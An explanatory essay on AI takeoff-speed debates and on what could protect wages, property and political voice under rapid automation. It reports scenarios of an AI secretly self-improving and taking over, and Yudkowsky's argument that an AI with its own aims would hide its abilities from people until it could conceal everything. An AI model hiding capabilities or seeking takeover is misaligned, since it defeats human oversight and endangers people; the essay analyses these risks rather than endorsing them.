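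Hanson told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) that Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He expects intelligence to be similarly fragmented, so an insight in one area would not give an AI an advantage everywhere. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he put the chance that an AI secretly improves itself, changes its goals and takes over at much less than 1 percent. Such a takeover would require a sudden, broad and secret advance, and he considers each of these traits rare.

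His claim about breadth has held up worst. One AI model can now write software, draft contracts and solve hard maths problems, so improving the model helps many industries at once. His claim about copying has held up better, since several companies sell models of similar ability. But AI companies try to keep their methods secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence from METR's report.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that Hanson's list left out "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next improvement. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better computer mouse made Engelbart's researchers slightly more productive, but a better AI researcher could design an even better one.

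Hanson later compared the fear of a single dominant project to fearing that a medieval blacksmith would invent industry by himself and make his town submit to him. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. One reply is that industrial Europe still came close to conquering the world. Trade and copying may therefore stop one company from taking over, but they may not protect people outside a group of companies, or a country, that advances together.

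### Whether growth would give a warning

The AI researcher Paul Christiano also expects AI to become extremely powerful but thinks its economic effects would give people more warning. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that a somewhat worse AI is easier to build and nearly as useful, so it should transform the economy before a stronger one exists. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

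AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when the economy doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found likely cases only thousands of years ago, including between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. Output figures for that period are mostly guesswork.

Christiano later illustrated the test with AI whose output adds to what people produce. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to tripling it. In the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to match human output, so total output has already doubled once. If human output grows by 2 percent a year, the economy passes the test as long as AI output grows by no more than about 3.1 times a year. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the economy fails, because total output rises by only about a fifth in the four years before the first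 year in which it doubles.

Christiano expects change to be slower than in this example, because for now people and AI produce more together than separately. Even so, he raised his estimate of the chance that the economy fails the test from about 30 percent in 2018 to 40 to 50 percent some years later.

Even Christiano's "slow takeoff," which would pass the test, would be very fast compared with the time that leases, degrees and legislation take. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year. If output doubled over eight years, then over four, two and one, it would rise sixteenfold in 15 years. Christiano wrote that the process would take only a few years and that people could easily fail to cope without preparation.

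Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the essay at length in an online chat. Christiano had described the opposing view as growth accelerating from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that he expects growth to stay near 5 percent, with no boom, until an AI suddenly kills everyone.

One of his reasons is that research prototypes are far ahead of what companies can sell, and regulation widens the gap. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output if approval and production still take months. An AI with aims of its own would also have a reason to hide its abilities. If it could conceal only 95 percent of its activity, its best plan would be to wait until it could conceal all of it, and until then nothing unusual would appear in the economy.

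He also expects small changes in design to cause large jumps in ability. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans have travelled to the moon and chimpanzees have come nowhere near doing so. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas AI companies try hard to make their products useful and would find such easy improvements early. This is a good reason to doubt the analogy, though companies can still miss improvements they don't yet know how to make.

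Their sharpest disagreement was about self-improvement. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in how many new neutrons each neutron releases can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If the average is 0.999, one starting neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If it is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations.

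The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* and mostly sided with Christiano. He reasoned that AI could do two thirds of the work on a research project, as interns already do in some laboratories, before it could do all of it, so human effort per discovery should shrink gradually.

A simple example suggests both men could be partly right. Suppose AI does some research tasks instantly, while the rest take people as long as before.

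| Share of research work done by AI | Speed of research, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 80 percent | 5 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |

If AI takes over another 10 percent of the work each year, research takes three years to go from 2 to 5 times its original speed and one more year to reach 10 times. After that, only experiments and computing power limit it. Smooth progress in automation could therefore end in a very abrupt speedup, though people would have had several years to notice it coming.

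Tom Davidson, who later worked on the model of linked research sectors, estimated how long this might take. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective computing power to train as AI able to do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Davidson expected the move from 20 percent to all tasks to take about three years, according to Alexander's review, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. For that to happen, effective computing power would have to grow more than twentyfold a year, so the estimate depends heavily on investment continuing to rise and AI speeding up its own development.

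### What has happened since 2025

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win was more likely than Christiano did. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but solving contest problems has little commercial value, so the result can't settle whether AI will transform the economy before it becomes dangerous.

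Christiano's account of self-improvement has held up better so far than Yudkowsky's. Christiano predicted that AI would help with research before it could do research alone, and METR found AI in that role at Anthropic. Yudkowsky could answer that a chain reaction just below its threshold would also look mild.

The economic test now looks harder to pass if powerful AI is close. If world output doubled during 2031, passing the test would require an earlier four-year doubling that began by the start of 2027, and world output is still growing only about 3 percent a year. Anyone who expects overwhelmingly capable AI by about 2030 should therefore expect the economy to fail the test, because weaker AI would not have had time to spread. If such AI is 15 or 20 years away, the test is still easy to pass.

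### Whether GDP would show it in time

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2020 that the test measures the wrong thing. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to influence how AI turns out. That point might come years before GDP speeds up, because changing the whole economy requires new products, factories and cheap machines, while gaining political power may not. An AI that costs $10,000 an hour is too expensive to replace office workers, but a government or political party could still find it worth buying. Rival governments could also keep their best systems off the market, so those systems would add little to output.

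His historical example is European conquest. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and by 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans. But world output did not start growing much faster until about 1850.

A critic replied that there had been early signs. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700, both very fast for the time. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. But the Aztecs had no warning from Britain's growth, because it happened on another continent and nobody was publishing the figures. National averages could similarly hide a fast change inside a few AI companies.

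GDP can also understate how much has changed. Suppose households always buy the same basket of goods, and AI makes half of it 10 times cheaper. The same income then buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the same income still buys only about 2 times as many. Real output is therefore similar in both cases, though the difference between the two technologies might matter a great deal to an army or a laboratory.

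None of this shows that the point of no return will come before the growth figures rise. Kokotajlo's scenarios depend on AI becoming good at politics or war before it is good at ordinary business, which is possible but hard to assess. Still, the scenarios weaken the case for waiting for the growth figures before reacting.

### Worker and machine at once

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in 2025 that economics training makes this kind of future harder to imagine. He was describing AI that can found companies, learn new skills and operate robots, and he stressed that it does not yet exist. Economists usually divide inputs into labour and capital, but such AI would resemble labour because it could find its own work, and capital because factories could make more of it.

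Byrnes combined two standard ideas. First, an economy has no fixed amount of work, so a larger workforce need not earn less per person in the long run. Second, manufactured goods tend to get cheaper as firms gain experience making them. Suppose an AI worker earns $10 an hour and costs $8, and each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fifth. After five doublings, the cost falls to $2.62 an hour. If the worker can still earn $10 an hour, firms have even more reason to build another. Byrnes concluded that the market for such AI has no equilibrium and would grow explosively.

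Several readers objected to that conclusion. A market can be in equilibrium at every moment while it grows, because the price of AI rises until buyers want no more than sellers have. Economists have studied growing economies this way for decades. Supplies of chips and electricity take time to expand, and the slowest-growing input limits the rest. Byrnes replied that brains run on sugar and water, so advanced AI has no fundamental need for rare materials. That may be true eventually, but it doesn't remove near-term limits such as the time it takes to build a power station.

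Other readers, including economists, agreed with him that many in the profession treat all AI as a tool. One economics professor prefers to divide inputs into physical work and information processing, whether people or machines do them. Others thought the real disagreement was about whether such AI is coming soon, and noted that a growing group of economists now studies it. Trammell and Korinek's models of full automation support this defence of the profession, since they use ordinary economic tools and produce explosive growth.

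Readers also asked who would buy everything. Byrnes answered that AI systems might pursue projects such as curing cancer, just as Jeff Bezos spends part of his fortune on rockets. A critic pointed out that Bezos can afford to lose that money, whereas companies that spent their funds on unprofitable projects would ruin their shareholders and lenders. That would restrain AI systems only if they still needed money from shareholders and lenders.

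His last objection was that economics courses focus on trade that benefits both sides and pay little attention to theft and conquest. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one would gain more by taking everything.

### What protects people who produce little

The usual economic answer is comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, people can still gain by doing the work in which their disadvantage is smallest and trading for the rest. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or make 4 deliveries in an hour, and a person can write one report or make one delivery. The person should make deliveries. If machines are plentiful and an hour of machine time costs $1, competition pushes the price of a report to 1 cent and a delivery to 25 cents. Ten hours of deliveries earn $2.50, enough to buy 250 reports, while ten hours of writing would produce only 10.

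But the wage depends on what the machine costs:

| Cost of an hour of machine time | Highest hourly wage for deliveries | Pay for ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 | $200 |
| $20 | $5 | $50 |
| $4 | $1 | $10 |
| $1 | $0.25 | $2.50 |

If the cheapest food and shelter cost $8 a day, a person with no other income cannot live on the wage in the last row. Machines may make food cheaper, but food and housing also need land and energy, and data-centre operators may be bidding for both.

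Comparative advantage guarantees only that people who trade do at least as well as they would without trading. Someone with a farm can go back to growing food, but few people in rich countries could support themselves that way. American horses and mules also had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work, but their number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because most of their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Wages hold up if machines stay scarce. If a machine can either earn $80 an hour writing reports or make four deliveries an hour, its owner won't use it for deliveries that pay less than $20 each. Wages are therefore best protected when computing power grows slowly. This protection also depends on the stronger side trading with the weaker one instead of taking its land.

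Unlike horses, people can own property. If output rises twentyfold, people who own 5 percent of it receive as much as the whole economy produces today. A small stake in a fast-growing sector could therefore replace a lifetime of wages. But most households own few shares, so the gains would go mainly to people who are already rich unless governments spread them. Owners can produce far less than the fast-growing sector and still receive income from it, but only if courts can make the stronger side pay dividends and rent to the weaker.

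Courts might keep enforcing pension rights because AI companies also need courts to enforce their contracts with one another. A company that helps destroy pension rights may worry that its own property will be next. This is a source of stability, but law can protect one group while excluding another. Colonial courts enforced contracts between settlers and still let them take land from the people who lived there.

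Enforcement also depends on the state's resources. In the yearly-doubling example, suppose a government collects a third of all output outside the fast-growing sector and nothing from the sector itself. Its revenue is three times the sector's output in year 7, about two fifths of it in year 10, and about a tenth in year 12. If the government taxes the sector at the same rate as everyone else, its revenue stays at a third of total output. But it has to establish that tax while it is still clearly stronger than the sector.

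Votes offer another kind of protection, because they don't depend on what a person produces. Pensioners do little paid work, yet the United States spends heavily on Social Security and Medicare. That is good evidence that a democracy can support people whose labour it doesn't need. Pensioners have an advantage, though, because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

Governments have also listened to ordinary people because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A strike has little force if AI can run the power stations, and a government with automated police needs fewer people to carry out its orders. People's political voice therefore depends on elected officials continuing to control the police, the army and the AI systems those forces use.

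Countries that live off oil give some idea of what can happen when a government gets rich without needing much labour. Norway saved much of its oil money in a public fund and spends part of the returns on public services. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person, but its ruling family took much of the money and most people stayed poor. Norway had strong courts and competitive elections long before it found oil in 1969, while Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship when large-scale production began in the 1990s.
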